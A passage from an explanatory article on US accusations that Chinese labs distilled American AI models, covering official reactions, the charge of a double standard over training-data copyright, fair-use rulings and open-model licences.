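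The spokesperson noted that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI and said China was willing to discuss the subject on equal terms. The Chinese government does not appear to have responded to the October report about Astra.

### Reactions to the October report

News outlets repeated the October report widely, but it seems to have drawn little public comment from anyone outside the three companies. No US official, rival lab or well-known researcher appears to have responded to it by name. The AI Cyber Defense Act came out on 22 October, six days before the report, so it can't have been a reaction to it. The Commerce Department did not cite distillation as its reason for either of its November measures.

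The report gave officials little new to act on. They had already accused both labs in September, backed by three security agencies, and the intelligence they said they had would support a sanction better than an anonymously sourced article behind a paywall. American officials may also have commented privately.

### The charge of a double standard

Chinese officials and many Western critics say that American AI companies are complaining about something they do themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without the owners' permission. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and other creators are suing American AI companies over this. In an earlier article on the White House's accusation, CyberScoop called the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

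The companies reply that training on publicly available material is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI has publicly defended this position since at least January 2024 and points out that it lets websites opt out. Anthropic also argued fair use when a group of authors sued it. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

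The charge of hypocrisy is stronger than the companies admit. Authors whose work the companies used held copyrights, which gave them a recognised legal claim, while OpenAI probably holds no copyright in most of what Astra writes. If permission is what matters, those authors had at least as good a complaint as OpenAI. The companies could answer that the Chinese labs broke a contract, but many publishers' websites also have terms that forbid scraping. A ruling like the one in the Bright Data case makes it easier for an AI company to scrape the web but harder for it to restrict the use of its own outputs.

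The companies have a better answer on purpose and methods. Copying a novel to teach a model about language doesn't usually produce a rival novel, but the Chinese labs allegedly copied a model's answers to build a direct competitor. In February 2025, a federal judge rejected a startup's fair-use defence partly because it had copied a legal publisher's material to build a competing search tool. Anthropic also alleges that payment cards and keys were stolen and that customers' private data was relayed. American labs' past downloads of pirated books don't excuse such conduct.

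The Chinese ministry's complaint that American companies distill Chinese models is weaker, because open licences such as R1's allow this. The comparison would be fairer if an American company had broken a Chinese model's licence. Such a dispute could arise over K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot uses its own licence for that model rather than a standard open one.
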